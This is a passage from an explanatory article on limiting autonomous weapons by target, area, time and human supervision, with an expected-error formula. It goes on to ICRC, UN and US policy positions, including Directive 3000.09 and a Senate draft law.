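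Limits work nearly as well for missile defence, since a missile can't surrender and carries no civilians. But limiting a weapon to missiles protects aircraft only if the weapon can tell the two apart. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a landing Tornado jet met them.

Sparrow also considered stricter limits on targets, which the American weapons engineer John Canning had championed:

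- A weapon could attack only other uncrewed machines. Sparrow thought in 2015 that this would leave little reason to build it. That judgement has dated, because drones and robots are now common at the front in Ukraine.
- It could attack only forces that are firing. They clearly haven't surrendered, but they would soon learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came near, and doing so isn't perfidy.
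- It could attack weapons instead of people. Canning imagined robots that cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubted that this was practical, and pointed out that disabling a tank's gun could kill the crew.

A rough formula shows how the limits combine. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

$E = r \times A \times T \times p$

where $r$ is the number of protected people who come into view per square kilometre per hour, $A$ is the area, $T$ is the time and $p$ is the chance that the weapon wrongly attacks each of them. In deep water $r$ is close to zero, so the area and time can be large. Suppose that in a town $r$ is 100 and $p$ is 1 in 1,000. Six hours over one square kilometre would then produce 0.6 mistaken attacks on average. Ten minutes over a quarter of a square kilometre would produce about 0.004, or one in every 240 missions.

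But covering the same area for the same six hours would take 144 of the short missions, and together they would produce 0.6 mistaken attacks again. Short missions reduce the total only if the commander reassesses the situation before each one and cancels those that have become too dangerous, so the time limit helps by making someone update their understanding.

A commander also has to know $r$ well enough to set the limits, which requires knowing who lives in a place and when they go out. The crews who misread the situations in Kabul and Uruzgan lacked much of that knowledge. Limits can therefore replace understanding in the weapon, but the person who sets them still has to understand the situation, and they work best where there is little to understand.

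Keeping a person on watch would help with changes after launch, but only if that person had time to look. If one operator supervised 20 drones and each found a target every ten minutes, the operator would have a new target to look at every 30 seconds on average.

### What official positions require

The ICRC wants states to combine all four kinds of limit. For autonomous weapons it would not ban outright, its 2021 position calls for restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. It also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to shut them down in time. The limits should be tight enough that a human can judge each specific attack, rather than making one general decision at the start of a long patrol.

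After the UN talks ended in November 2026, the ICRC repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", JURIST reports. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The expert group's draft is still to come, and the talks have set no common rule on how recently a commander must have checked the situation.

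American policy is set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates to November 2012 and the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguous language from the first version. On a loose reading, a commander could satisfy this requirement by judging the situation once, at launch.

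The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator, but it sets no maximum for either the time or the area. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that it also requires realistic testing and, with some exceptions, approval by senior officials before development.

These officials don't necessarily control how much a human decides in practice. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security, some weapons in service could operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. New orders could take the human out of target selection without any change to the weapon.

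The directive may soon change. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to rewrite it. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would keep the phrase about human judgment but spell out some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

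The Senate draft would also create a record of failures and near misses. This could eventually give commanders a better estimate of $p$, the weapon's error rate, which they need to set sensible limits. But the Pentagon office that would oversee the testing faces a two-thirds cut in this year's budget request.
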